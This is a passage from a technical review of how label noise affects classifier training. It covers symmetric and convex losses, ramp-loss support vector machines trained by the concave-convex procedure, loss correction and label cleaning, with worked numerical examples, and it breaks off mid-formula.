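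Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, repeated the test with ten sets of 800 examples and also measured errors against the clean labels. AdaBoost got 24.3% wrong and LogitBoost 22.6%. LogitBoost's scores separated the far examples and the pullers well but placed the penalizers almost at random, which alone accounts for an error of about 25%. Freund points out that this is underfitting. The classifier does badly on its own training set, so it has not memorised the flipped labels, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

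Freund's own booster, RobustBoost, uses a nonconvex loss that changes during training and gives little weight to examples with very negative margins. Its clean error was 5.5% with a target margin of zero and 0.9% with a target of 0.2. In a similar comparison on this distribution, *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) gives test errors of 28.2% for a version of AdaBoost, 26.6% for LogitBoost and 9.8% for a nonconvex method. The first two nearly match Freund's figures measured against flipped labels, so the test labels were probably flipped too, and 9.8% would then be close to perfect.

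These results come from a distribution that Long and Servedio designed to defeat convex losses, so they are little evidence of how often ordinary data have this structure. Repeating the hinge calculation for the 21 features, with unlimited data and no penalty, gives a threshold noise rate of 6/67, or about 9%. Below it, the hinge loss recovers the full majority vote. Above it, there are many minimisers, and the one with the shortest weight vector is the equal vote of the first eleven features, which gets half of all examples wrong. The 10% noise in the experiments is just above this threshold, so at a slightly lower rate the hinge loss would have recovered the majority vote. The boosters minimise other losses, so their thresholds will differ.

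### Is the linear model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from the theorem. They attribute the failure to the linear model, not to the convex loss or the boosting algorithm.

The log loss can fail in this example even though it is "proper", which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. After uniform flips, each of the four examples has the label +1 with probability 1 - η, which is above one half. A model that predicted this probability everywhere would classify all four correctly and have the lowest possible expected loss. But a linear score without an offset cannot give this probability at all three distinct inputs, so training cannot reach that minimum.

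Mansour and colleagues also extend the negative result to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, which Long and Servedio's definition excludes. With enough noise and asymmetry, the best linear classifier under such a loss gets three of the four examples wrong.

Their constructive answer is an algorithm called ModaBoost, which keeps a convex loss but can train several kinds of model. In each round, it does the following:

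1. It selects a region of the input space.
2. It finds a simple rule that does somewhat better than chance on the weighted examples in that region.
3. It chooses the rule's coefficient to minimise the loss there and adds the weighted rule to the score, but only inside the region.
4. It updates the weights of the examples in the region according to their new scores.

The result is a linear classifier if the region is always the whole input space, and a decision tree if each region is a leaf of a growing tree. Other choices of region give nearest-neighbour classifiers and branching programs, which resemble decision trees whose branches can merge.

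On Long and Servedio's data, ModaBoost fails when it trains a linear classifier and succeeds with the other models. A decision tree needs only one step, because a constant prediction at its root is already correct. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports experiments with three standard losses and one asymmetric loss. Trees and nearest neighbours recovered the correct probabilities throughout. The linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy when γ was below a threshold, which tended to rise with the noise rate, as it does for the hinge loss in the table above.

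This refutes the popular summary that label noise defeats every convex loss. The 2022 version collects dozens of citations of the theorem, most of which leave out the restriction to linear models. Long and Servedio were more careful, explaining that a method that can use any function could keep the loss equally low on all its errors by giving every example the same low confidence. They also pointed to boosters that build branching programs and provably tolerate uniform noise at any rate below one half.

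The theorem still holds for linear classifiers, but changing the loss removes the failure, as changing the model does. Minimising the 0-1 loss over the same linear classifiers gets all four examples right. The failure needs both a convex loss of this kind and a model too limited to adjust its scores separately, so it is hard to justify blaming only one of them. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already described both remedies and their drawbacks in 2015. A nonconvex loss is harder to minimise, and a richer model needs more data. Mansour and colleagues concede in the 2022 version that someone who wants to keep a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, might have to give up convexity.

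The demonstration is also easy because every correct label is +1. This is why the tree succeeds in a single step, and adding an offset to the linear classifier would have worked equally well. With the mirror-image examples included, a constant prediction gets half of all the examples wrong, but one split on the first coordinate separates the classes.

A more serious limitation is that Mansour and colleagues train on the whole input space and don't analyse how well the models predict new inputs. Every input in their training set has several copies, and most copies have the correct label, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can find that label by majority vote. In most real data sets each input occurs only once, so a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest example will also copy flipped labels. Its error rate will be about the noise rate, even where the classes are far apart.

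A Gaussian kernel gives a support vector machine a richer model than a linear kernel does. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function, minimising the expected hinge loss gives the same clean accuracy with and without uniform flips. With a finite sample, a large penalty C on training errors still lets the machine fit individual flipped labels.

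## What must a loss be like for random flips to cancel out?

A richer model can avoid the damage that uniform noise does to convex losses, but keeping a linear classifier means changing the loss instead. Ghosh and colleagues show that it is enough for the losses at margins m and -m to add up to the same constant for every m. A loss with this property is called symmetric. It isn't enough for the loss to be nonconvex or bounded.

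### The symmetry theorem

Let L(m) be the loss at margin m, measured against the correct label. A flip changes the margin to -m, so under uniform noise the expected loss on an example is

(1 - η) · L(m) + η · L(-m).

If L(m) + L(-m) = K, then L(-m) equals K - L(m), and the expected loss becomes

(1 - 2η) · L(m) + ηK.

Averaging over the population gives the theorem:

noisy risk = (1 - 2η) · clean risk + ηK.

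The term ηK is the same for every classifier, and 1 - 2η is positive at any noise rate below one half, so flips shrink the differences in risk between classifiers without changing their order. The classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk, whatever the model, and finding it doesn't require knowing η. The 0-1 loss has K = 1, which gives the formula for measured error rates, η + (1 - 2η)R.

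| Loss | At m = 5 and -5 | Sum | At m = 0.5 and -0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + eᵐ) | 0.007 and 0.993 | 1 | 0.378 and 0.622 | 1 |
| Hinge | 0 and 6 | 6 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 |
| Squared error | 16 and 36 | 52 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 2.5 |

For the 0-1, ramp and sigmoid losses, the losses for the two labels add up to a constant, except that the 0-1 loss counts both labels as mistakes at a margin of exactly zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues avoid this exception by setting the loss there to one half. For the ramp loss, the sum is (1 - m) + (1 + m) = 2 when the margin m is between -1 and 1, and 0 + 2 = 2 outside that range.

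The hinge loss also meets this condition for margins between -1 and 1, but outside that range the sum of its values at m and -m is 1 + |m|. Under uniform noise, its risk is therefore (1 - 2η) times the clean risk, plus 2η, plus η times the average of max(0, |m| - 1). The last term penalizes confident answers and causes all the damage in the earlier examples. A strong penalty on the weights removes this term by keeping every margin between -1 and 1.

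### The three inputs again

In Manwani and Sastry's example, the inputs 5 and 10 belong to the negative class, 11 belongs to the positive class, and η is 0.3. The hinge loss put the boundary at 8. The table adds the ramp loss, averaged over the inputs, for the same three classifiers.

| w and b | Boundary | Clean ramp loss | Noisy ramp loss | Noisy hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and -21 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
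| 1/5 and -2 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 and -8/3 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The noisy ramp loss is 0.4 times the clean one plus 0.6, as the theorem requires. In the last two rows, all margins lie between -1 and 1, so the ramp and hinge losses agree. They differ only in the first row, because the easy input has a margin of 11 there. Its flipped copies have a hinge loss of 12 but a ramp loss of 2.

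Any boundary strictly between 10 and 11 gives a clean ramp loss of zero if w is large enough. The smallest such w is 2, which puts the boundary at 10.5, so a small penalty on w selects that solution. With 100 copies of each input, 30 of them flipped, and the usual penalty ½w², the ramp objective has its minimum at w = 2 and b = -21 for every C from 0.05 upwards. The hinge loss boundary is at 8 throughout that range.

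### Unequal flip rates

Suppose positive labels flip at rate η₁ and negative labels at rate η₂. A symmetric loss alone no longer preserves the ranking, but Ghosh and colleagues show that reweighting restores it. One multiplies the loss of every example with an observed negative label by

k = (1 - η₁ + η₂) / (1 - η₂ + η₁).

With this weight, ignoring constants, a true positive contributes (1 - η₁ - kη₁) times its clean loss, and a true negative contributes (k(1 - η₂) - η₂) times its clean loss. The chosen k makes the two multipliers equal, and they are positive as long as η₁ + η₂ is below 1.

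In the earlier example, where 40% of positive labels were flipped and negatives were left intact, classifier A had a lower measured error rate on the noisy test data (21%) than classifier B (24%), even though B was better. With k = 3/7, the weighted error is 0.107 for A and 0.103 for B, which correctly ranks B first. The weight depends only on the difference between the two flip rates, so a single number has to be estimated.

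Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues had already proved this for the 0-1 loss in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They also recommend the same weights for convex losses, including the hinge loss, and call the resulting method provably noise-tolerant. Their theorem can't be right as printed, because it implies that the weighted hinge loss succeeds with any model that contains a perfect classifier. When the two rates are equal, k is 1 and the method is an ordinary support vector machine, which gets half of Long and Servedio's four examples wrong even though a perfect linear classifier exists. The proof supports a weaker statement, which also requires the model to be able to come close to the lowest weighted hinge loss that any function could achieve.

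One of their headline results, over 88% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped, also comes from equal flip rates. An ordinary support vector machine achieved it on a data set called "banana", where accuracy with clean labels was 90.8%. The classes in that data set need a curved boundary, so the result is evidence for flexible models and not for reweighting.

Under input-dependent noise, each input has its own flip probability ηₓ, and the expected symmetric loss is (1 - 2ηₓ) · L(m) + ηₓK. The multiplier varies between inputs, so the ranking of classifiers can change. In a 16-point example from Manwani and Sastry that uses the 0-1 loss, the best linear classifier gets two points wrong. When the flip probability is 12.5% at one of those two points and 40% at three points the classifier gets right, a different line that gets four points wrong has the lower noisy risk.

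If some classifier has zero clean loss everywhere, no choice of multipliers can make another one better, and a symmetric loss tolerates any input-dependent noise below one half. If the lowest clean risk is instead a small number ε, Ghosh and colleagues bound the harm. The noisy minimiser's clean losses, weighted by 1 - 2ηₓ, average no more than those of the clean minimiser, and so no more than ε. Every weight is at least 1 - 2η_max, where η_max is the highest flip probability at any input. The noisy minimiser's clean risk is therefore at most

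ε / (1 - 2η_max).

If flip probabilities are at most 40%, this is 5ε. The ramp loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so a clean ramp risk of 0.02 guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after such noise.

The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, so it can't meet the zero-loss condition. Ghosh and colleagues add a parameter β that multiplies the margin and makes the loss steeper. They state that above some value of β, the sigmoid and ramp losses tolerate input-dependent noise whenever a perfect classifier exists. They show that a suitable β exists for each competing classifier, but not that one value works against all of them. For a linear classifier, raising β has the same effect as lengthening the weight vector, so β matters only when something limits the vector's length.

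The hinge loss has no comparable guarantee. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) proves that for every bound on the flip probability there is a distribution on which minimising the hinge loss leaves some excess error, however large the sample. An earlier negative result relied on the hinge loss's sensitivity to errors far from the boundary, but this one holds under much milder conditions. Squared error also loses its tolerance to flipped labels. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points around a circle, with the upper half positive and the lower half negative, and flipped labels with probability 0.4 on two opposite arcs. The least-squares boundary turned by about 20 degrees and misclassified four points.

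The symmetry condition also works for labels on pairs of examples. *RoLNiP* (Maheshwara and Manwani, 2023) trains a classifier from pairs labelled only as "same class" or "different class". If these labels flip uniformly at a rate below one half, a symmetric loss again has the same minimiser with and without the flips. The method requires the two classes to differ in size, because its formula divides by the difference between their proportions.

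### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem averages over all possible sets of flips, but a real training set contains only one. Suppose it has 100 different inputs and 20 flipped labels. A classifier that predicts every true label with a margin of at least 1 has a total ramp loss of 40, while one that fits all the given labels, including the flipped ones, with the same margins has a total of zero. A support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel and a large C can fit them all, and a symmetric loss does not prevent this. Ghosh and colleagues' plausibility argument for finite samples assumes a simple model and many examples. Noise also increases the number of examples needed, because it shrinks the gap in expected loss between two classifiers to 1 - 2η times its clean size without a matching reduction in the random variation in a sample.

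Like the definition of tolerance, the theorem covers only the global minimum, which a solver may miss when the loss is nonconvex.

Symmetry is sufficient for tolerance but not necessary. Squared error is far from symmetric, yet linear least squares tolerates uniform noise. The noise does change how squared error ranks other classifiers. With clean labels, a margin of 1 has a squared error of 0 and a margin of 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64. At η = 0.3, the order reverses, because the expected losses become 1.2 and 0.88. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a loss must be symmetric if uniform noise is never to reverse such a ranking, on any data and for any pair of classifiers, including those that choose their scores at random.

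### Why a bounded loss may still fail

A hinge loss capped at 1 instead of 2 is bounded but not symmetric. Its values at 0.5 and -0.5 add up to 1.5, while those at 5 and -5 add up to 1. The sum is largest near the boundary, so flips penalise answers close to it, the opposite of their effect under the hinge loss.

This can change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and a model that can produce only two classifiers. Classifier A gets both inputs right with margin 0.6. Classifier B has margin 1 on one input and -1 on the other, so it is wrong half the time.

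| Average loss | Ceiling 1, clean | Ceiling 1, η = 0.3 | Ceiling 2, clean | Ceiling 2, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always right | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| B, right half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the ceiling at 1, noise can give the worse classifier a lower expected loss than the better one. This does not happen if some classifier in the model gives every example a margin of at least 1, because its expected loss under noise is then η, the lowest possible value. The lower ceiling is therefore harmless when the data are well separated and there are few limits on the weights. When classes overlap or regularisation is strong, the theorem does not guarantee that the lower ceiling is harmless.

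Van Rooyen and colleagues found a more serious failure in the loss used by the boosting method TangentBoost, (2 arctan(m) - 1)². This loss is nonconvex and never exceeds about 17, but it isn't symmetric. They tested it on Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 1/60 and 30% noise, computing the risk over a fine grid of weight vectors. The minimum was at (0.2, 1.3), which misclassifies half the examples. A hundred runs of a standard solver from random starting points all ended at nearly the same place.

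A bounded loss limits how much any single example can add to the total, which protects against a few extreme examples. Symmetry makes the effects of many random flips cancel on average. A symmetric loss that is never negative is also bounded, since L(m) = K - L(-m) can't exceed K. A symmetric loss can be unbounded if it is allowed to go below zero.

### The one convex loss that qualifies

If L is convex, so is its mirror image L(-m). But symmetry makes L(-m) equal to K - L(m), which is concave. Only a straight line is both convex and concave, so the only convex loss that qualifies, up to scaling and shifting, is 1 - m, which van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss. It is the hinge loss without the flat part, so it keeps falling as the margin grows and is negative for margins above 1. Long and Servedio's 2010 theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem covers only losses that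 approach zero.

Without a limit on the weights, the unhinged loss has no minimum, since scaling up a good classifier always lowers it. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and no offset, setting the slope to zero gives

w = (1/λ) · average of y·x.

Training therefore takes a single averaging step. When the classes are equally common, w points from the mean of the negative inputs to the mean of the positive ones, so the result is called a centroid classifier. Uniform noise and λ change only the length of w, so λ doesn't need tuning for classification.

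A support vector machine with a very small C reaches the same solution. This happens whenever λ is at least R², where R is the length of the longest feature vector, because every score then stays between -1 and 1, where the hinge loss equals 1 - m. For n training examples, the equivalent condition is C ≤ 1/(nR²). With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 examples, this becomes C ≤ 0.001, a thousandth of scikit-learn's default. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, as regularisation grows, the solutions for smooth convex losses of Long and Servedio's type approach the same direction.

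Because the loss is unbounded, one distant flipped example can still ruin the classifier. In the earlier data, with ten positives at 1, ten negatives at -1 and no offset, the sum of y·x is 20. Adding a positive example at 21 with its label flipped changes the sum to -1, which reverses every prediction. Under the ramp loss, the flipped example contributes no gradient.

Long and Servedio raised a more basic objection in 2021: the classifier can be bad before anyone flips a label. Their data again have only positive labels:

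- (1, 0), with probability 1/4.
- (γ, √(1 - γ²)), with probability 1/4.
- (γ, -2γ), with probability 1/2.

The sign of the first coordinate classifies all of them correctly. At γ = 0.05, the average of y·x is about (0.288, 0.200), so the score of the third input is 0.05 × 0.288 - 0.1 × 0.200, or about -0.006. The unhinged loss therefore gets half the data wrong at every noise rate from zero up to one half. The same happens for any γ below 0.0901. The unhinged loss still satisfies the definition of tolerance because its error is 50% with or without flips. On the same clean data, the hinge and ramp losses can both reach zero with a correct classifier, and by the symmetry theorem the ramp loss keeps its correct minimisers under uniform noise.

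The unhinged loss falls as much when a correct answer becomes more confident as when a wrong answer improves by the same amount. Two inputs far from the origin can therefore outweigh a more common input close to it.

The tolerant loss often does well on ordinary data. In van Rooyen and colleagues' experiments on the Iris data, its mean error at 40% noise was 13%, against 35% for the hinge loss. But on another of their data sets, its error was 19% whether none, 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped, while the hinge loss's error rose from 5% to 15% to 21%, so the tolerant loss was better only at the 20% rate. Long and Servedio point out that the centroid classifier is closely related to a simple probabilistic model in which each class is a round cloud of points. The classifier should be accurate when the data roughly fit that model.

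### Correcting the loss when the rates are known

Someone who knows the flip rates has more choice. Natarajan and colleagues replace L with a corrected loss whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. For uniform noise it is

[(1 - η) · L(m) - η · L(-m)] / (1 - 2η),

where m is now the margin against the observed label. With the hinge loss and η = 0.2, the corrected loss is -2 at a margin of 5 and 8 at a margin of -5. An example with a correct margin of 5 keeps its label 80% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is 0.8 × (-2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0, exactly its clean hinge loss.

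*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that, under uniform noise, the corrected 0-1 loss is just the original loss rescaled and shifted. The same is true of every symmetric loss, which is why these losses work even when the noise rate is unknown.

For the log loss, the correction amounts to adding a straight line. Since log(1 + eᵐ) = m + log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the corrected loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) - ηm / (1 - 2η).

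This is still convex. The line offsets, on average, the penalty that flips put on confident correct answers. Squared error behaves the same way, with a line four times as steep. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) uses this fact to simplify the correction. Label noise affects only the linear part of such a loss, which depends on the labels only through the average of y·x, so one can estimate the clean value of that average from the noisy labels and leave the rest of the loss unchanged.

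The corrected hinge loss isn't convex. At η = 0.2, its slope is -4/3 when the margin m is below -1, -5/3 between -1 and 1, and -1/3 above 1. The slope falls at m = -1, and a convex function's slope can't fall as m increases. Natarajan and colleagues prove that with enough data the total loss is still close to a convex function. They suggest minimising the largest convex function that lies below the total loss, but concede that this function is generally hard to compute.

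Correction also increases the amount of data needed. Under uniform noise, the corrected loss can be 1/(1 - 2η) times as steep as the original. At η = 0.4 that is five times as steep, and the guarantee then needs about 25 times as many examples. The corrected log loss also has no lower bound, so a model flexible enough to fit every noisy label can keep lowering it by enlarging its scores. This makes regularisation essential.

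The flip rates are seldom known in practice, so Natarajan and colleagues chose them by cross-validation on noisy data. Their results on six benchmark data sets, averaged over three splits, are mixed. On the breast cancer data with 20% of labels flipped, the corrected log loss had the best accuracy of five methods, 70.1%, but always predicting the larger class would give about 70.7%. On the image data it reached 82.5%, against 92.0% for a support vector machine with tuned class weights. They also report that accuracy changed little when they supplied wrong rates. Some of this stability may come from data sets on which no method did much better than always predicting the larger class.

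*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) keeps any convex loss convex by weighting each example. The weight compares the probability of the observed label at that input with the probability that a flip produced it. At η = 0.2, an input deep inside the positive class has a positive label 80% of the time. Its positive copies get weight 1.25, and its negative copies get weight 0. The label probabilities are hard to estimate, and under uniform noise, anyone who can estimate them accurately could predict the more probable label without reweighting.

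### Cleaning the labels first

A third way to keep a convex loss is to collect several labels for each example and train on the majority vote. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, consider data for which some linear rule predicts the more probable label at every input. For any nonnegative convex loss of the margin, they construct such data on which training with single labels gives a weight vector almost at right angles to the correct one. With majority votes as the training labels, the classifier's error approaches the best possible as the number of votes per example grows. Their general theorem requires a loss that approaches zero for large margins, as the hinge and log losses do, and excludes inputs where the top labels are tied.

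In the three-input example, the hinge loss finds the right boundary when the noise rate is below 12.5%. If each annotator errs independently 30% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, the majority of seven 12.6% and the majority of nine 9.9%, so it takes nine votes per input to get below the limit. If the easy negative is at -87 instead of 5, the limit is 1% and it takes 31 votes. Collecting more inputs with one label each wouldn't help in either case, because at 30% noise the hinge loss has the wrong minimum even with unlimited data.

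Voting also reduces input-dependent noise if the correct label is the more probable one at every input, but inputs with a flip probability near one half need many votes. When each example has only one label, Cheng and Duchi suggest a vote among its nearest neighbours, which assumes that nearby inputs usually belong to the same class. Votes from several annotators can also fail because people tend to make the same mistakes. If most annotators misread the same faint shadow on a scan, adding more votes makes the wrong label more likely to win.

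## How are truncated losses trained, and what does that cost?

The ramp loss tolerates uniform noise only if the solver finds its global minimum, and no fast method guarantees that for a nonconvex loss. The usual compromise is to solve a short series of ordinary support vector machine problems. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) trained support vector machines with the ramp loss this way, using the concave-convex procedure, an existing method for functions that are the sum of a convex and a concave part.

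### The concave-convex procedure

The ramp loss is max(0, 1 - m) - max(0, -1 - m). Its first hinge and the penalty ½‖w‖² together form the ordinary support vector machine objective, which is convex. The second hinge is subtracted, so it contributes a concave term. The procedure replaces this term with its tangent at the current classifier. The tangent is linear, so the resulting problem is convex.

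For an example with a margin above -1, the tangent is zero, so the example keeps its ordinary hinge loss. For a margin below -1, the tangent is 1 + m, and adding it to the hinge loss gives max(2, 1 + m). This is flat until the margin reaches 1, so the example no longer pulls on the boundary. The full procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary support vector machine.
2. Find the training examples with margins below -1.
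3. Give these examples the loss max(2, 1 + m) and all others the hinge loss, then retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set of examples found in step 2 stops changing.

The procedure sets examples aside without deleting them, so an example's hinge loss counts again if a later classifier gives it a margin above -1. In the formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, the weight αᵢ of a set-aside example must lie between -C and 0 instead of between 0 and C, so an existing solver needs only different limits on the weights.

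### A worked example with five points

Suppose the correct labels are negative at -2 and 0 and positive at 3, 8 and 10, but the label at 10 is flipped. The penalty parameter C is 1. The table shows the classifier at each stage, then a different solution the procedure reaches from a bad starting point.

| Stage | Set aside | w and b | Boundary | Margins at -2, 0, 3, 8 and 10 | Ramp objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
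| Ordinary machine | none | 1/4 and -1 | 4 | 1.5, 1, -0.25, 1, -1.5 | 3.28 |
| After retraining | 10 | 2/3 and -1 | 1.5 | 2.33, 1, 1, 4.33, -5.67 | 2.22 |
| From a bad start | -2 and 0 | -1 and 9 | 9 | -11, -9, 6, 1, 1 | 4.50 |

The ordinary machine gets the input 3 wrong. Only the flipped point has a margin below -1, so the procedure sets it aside and retrains. The boundary moves to 1.5, which classifies all five inputs correctly. The flipped point's margin is now even lower, so it remains the only point set aside and the procedure stops.

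The bad start is a machine trained only on the points 8 and 10. These have opposite labels, so it puts the boundary at 9 and predicts +1 to the left of it. The two correct negatives then have margins of -11 and -9, and the procedure sets them aside. The other three points already have margins of at least 1, so retraining on them changes nothing. The final classifier gets three of the five inputs wrong, including the one whose label was flipped.

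Six pairs of these points have opposite labels. Starting from any of the four pairs that exclude the flipped point leads to the boundary at 1.5, and starting from either of the two that include it leads to the boundary at 9. Someone who tried several starts could still pick the better boundary without clean labels, because it has the lower ramp objective.

### What the procedure guarantees

The tangent to a concave function never runs below it, so the objective of each convex problem is at least as high as the ramp objective everywhere and equal to it at the current classifier. Minimising the convex problem therefore can't raise the ramp objective. Collobert and colleagues add that the ramp objective falls strictly whenever the set changes, so the procedure must stop, because there are only finitely many sets. The number of possible sets doubles with every example, but in their experiments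 a few rounds were enough.

If no margin is exactly -1 when the procedure stops, the ramp objective and the last convex objective are identical near the solution, so the solution is a local minimum of the ramp objective. It may not be the global minimum, as the boundary at 9 shows.

Starting from the ordinary support vector machine does not prevent this. In the earlier data with ten positives at 1 and ten negatives at -1, a flipped positive at 25 makes the ordinary machine give every input a score of -1. The flipped example then has a margin of 1, so the procedure never sets it aside and returns the same useless classifier, which has a ramp objective of 20. The correct classifier, with w = 1 and b = 0, has a ramp objective of 2.5. The global minimum of the ramp objective ignores the distant flipped example, but the procedure does not reach it from this starting point.

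When some margins are exactly -1, the procedure can even stop where the objective still slopes downwards. This happens in the three-input example with 100 copies of each input and C = 1. With the ordinary machine's boundary at 8, the flipped copies at 5 and 11 have margins of exactly -1. Collobert and colleagues set aside only examples with margins strictly below -1, so in exact arithmetic their procedure stops at once and keeps the wrong boundary. If examples at exactly -1 are also set aside, one round of retraining moves the boundary to 10.5 and lowers the ramp objective from about 247 to 182. On a computer, rounding errors could determine which of these happens.

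### Why researchers truncated the hinge loss

Nonconvex losses were originally meant to match the 0-1 loss more closely, rather than to tolerate flipped labels. Collobert and colleagues describe earlier work with this aim, including a sigmoid loss for support vector machines in 2002. A 2003 proof showed that the error of another method, ψ-learning, quickly approaches the best possible rate. But by 2005 a comparable result existed for the hinge loss under similar assumptions, so ψ-learning's theoretical advantage no longer looked certain.

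Collobert and colleagues wanted to make training and prediction faster. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified training example becomes a support vector, and both slow down as support vectors accumulate. In large samples, the share of training examples that are support vectors approaches twice the lowest error rate the model can achieve. With 10% uniform label noise, that share is at least a fifth, however easy the clean problem is. Under the ramp loss, examples on the flat part of the loss are not support vectors.

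They tested this on 7,329 handwritten digits, separating zeros from the rest with 10% label noise. The hinge loss produced 3,317 support vectors and the truncated loss 601. Both had a test error of 0.5%. About 730 labels were wrong, so the truncated loss must have excluded at least 130 of the mislabelled examples from its support vectors.

In *Robust truncated hinge loss support vector machines*, Wu and Liu (2007) cited sensitivity to outliers and the large number of support vectors as reasons for truncation. *Robust truncated-hinge-loss support vector machines*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, extends their approach to more than two classes. The symmetry theorem for the ramp loss came later, in 2014.

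The best ceiling can differ between the two aims. On the Adult census data, Collobert and colleagues found that the number of support vectors grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set with a ceiling of 2, but roughly in proportion to the square root of its size with a ceiling of 1. The lower ceiling makes the machine smaller, but the loss no longer has the symmetry that the noise-tolerance theorem requires. In their main comparison they chose the ceiling by validation, so it doesn't test the symmetric loss specifically.

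### How long does training take?

When Collobert and colleagues started from the ordinary machine, ramp-loss training took less than twice as long as training that machine, because the later rounds involved fewer support vectors and ran faster. They then started from a machine trained on a random subset of the data, and a third of the digits or a tenth of the Adult data was enough to match the hinge loss's accuracy. With this start, ramp-loss training was more than twice as fast as training the ordinary machine on the digits and more than four times as fast on Adult.

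Starting from a random subset of the data can also avoid a single extreme example. A random third leaves out the flipped point at 25 two times in three, and the procedure then has a good chance of setting that point aside. But under uniform noise, a random subset contains about the same share of flipped labels as the full data, so starting from one doesn't solve the general problem.

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues reported very different timings. They trained on up to 30,000 synthetic points from two overlapping clouds and added no label flips. The table gives their averages over 50 runs with 30,000 points.

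| Loss | Training method | Seconds | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | LIBSVM, a standard library | 2.544 | 98.06% |
| Ramp | Concave-convex procedure | 2,886 | 97.92% |
| Hybrid truncated | Alternating-direction method | 0.031 | 98.09% |
| 0-1 | Alternating-direction method | 0.012 | 98.06% |

Here the ramp loss took over 1,100 times as long to train as the hinge loss, and its training time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,533 seconds. On a9a, a version of the Adult data almost the same size as the 2006 version, the ramp loss took 1,714 seconds and the hinge loss took 75, a 23-fold difference.

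The solver inside each training round is probably the cause of such ratios, since a few extra rounds can't account for them. On the synthetic data, increasing the number of points sixfold multiplied the ramp loss's time by 137 and the hinge loss's by 24. The ramp loss's growth is close to cubic, which is typical of general-purpose solvers that work with the full matrix of kernel values. LIBSVM avoids much of that work. The timings are a good reason to avoid a slow inner solver, but they don't show that the ramp loss itself takes a thousand times as long to train.

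The accuracies are little help in judging the losses either, because all four methods come close to the best possible accuracy, which is about 98.0% given the positions and spreads of the two clouds.

### The alternating-direction method

The fast method in Yang and colleagues' comparison gives every training example its own variable for the shortfall 1 - m, then alternates between two easy problems. With the classifier fixed, a formula gives the best shortfall for each example separately, even though the loss is nonconvex. With the shortfalls fixed, the method finds new weights by solving a set of linear equations. Each example also has a multiplier, a variable that gradually forces its shortfall to agree with the classifier's actual margin.

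A working set makes this faster because the equations for the weights then include only some of the examples, roughly those currently on the sloping part of the loss. On a data set with 9,888 training examples, the working set fell below 5% of the data after several iterations, and the method converged in about 20 iterations. The 0-1 loss was just as fast with the same kind of solver, so the speed doesn't depend on the shape of the hybrid loss.

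Like the hinge loss capped at 1, the hybrid loss is flat for every negative margin and isn't symmetric, so the noise-tolerance theorem doesn't apply to it.

The convergence guarantee is weak too. Yang and colleagues prove that if the iterations converge, the limit meets certain stationarity conditions. They call this global convergence, but the limit need not be the global minimum. They also state that every point meeting the conditions is a local minimum, which isn't always true. The classifier with w = 0 and b = 0 meets the conditions on any data set, for a suitable value of the method's step parameter. But with one positive example at 1, one negative example at -1, C = 1 and b = 0, the objective is 2 - 3.1w² for small positive w. This falls as w grows, so w = 0 isn't a local minimum.

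### Gradient descent and exact methods

The sigmoid loss is smooth, so plain gradient descent can minimise it. Ghosh and colleagues did this for linear classifiers, updating the weights after each randomly chosen example. They ran it from three starting points and kept the result with the lowest final loss.

Training has trouble recovering from a bad starting classifier because the sigmoid loss is nearly flat at large negative margins. When the steepness parameter β is 4, the slope has magnitude 1 at a margin of zero but only about 0.001 at a margin of -2, so a correctly labelled example that the starting classifier puts at -2 has almost no effect on training. Starting with weights close to zero avoids this problem. All slopes are then nearly equal, so the first full gradient step goes in the same direction as the unhinged loss's solution, which tolerates uniform label noise.

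Ghosh and colleagues minimized the 0-1 loss with learning automata, which draw the weights at random and adjust the distributions according to the resulting mistakes. For linear classifiers, this method converges to the global minimum if its steps are small enough. It was so slow that they reported results on only two data sets. On one, with 20 features, its accuracy under uniform noise fell only to 97.8%, while the ramp and sigmoid losses trained with gradient descent fell to about 93%. All three losses are symmetric, so part of the gap may come from how the losses were optimized.

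An exact method for the ramp loss has to decide which examples to set aside. Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is set aside and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ (ξᵢ + 2zᵢ), with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 - mᵢ - Mzᵢ,

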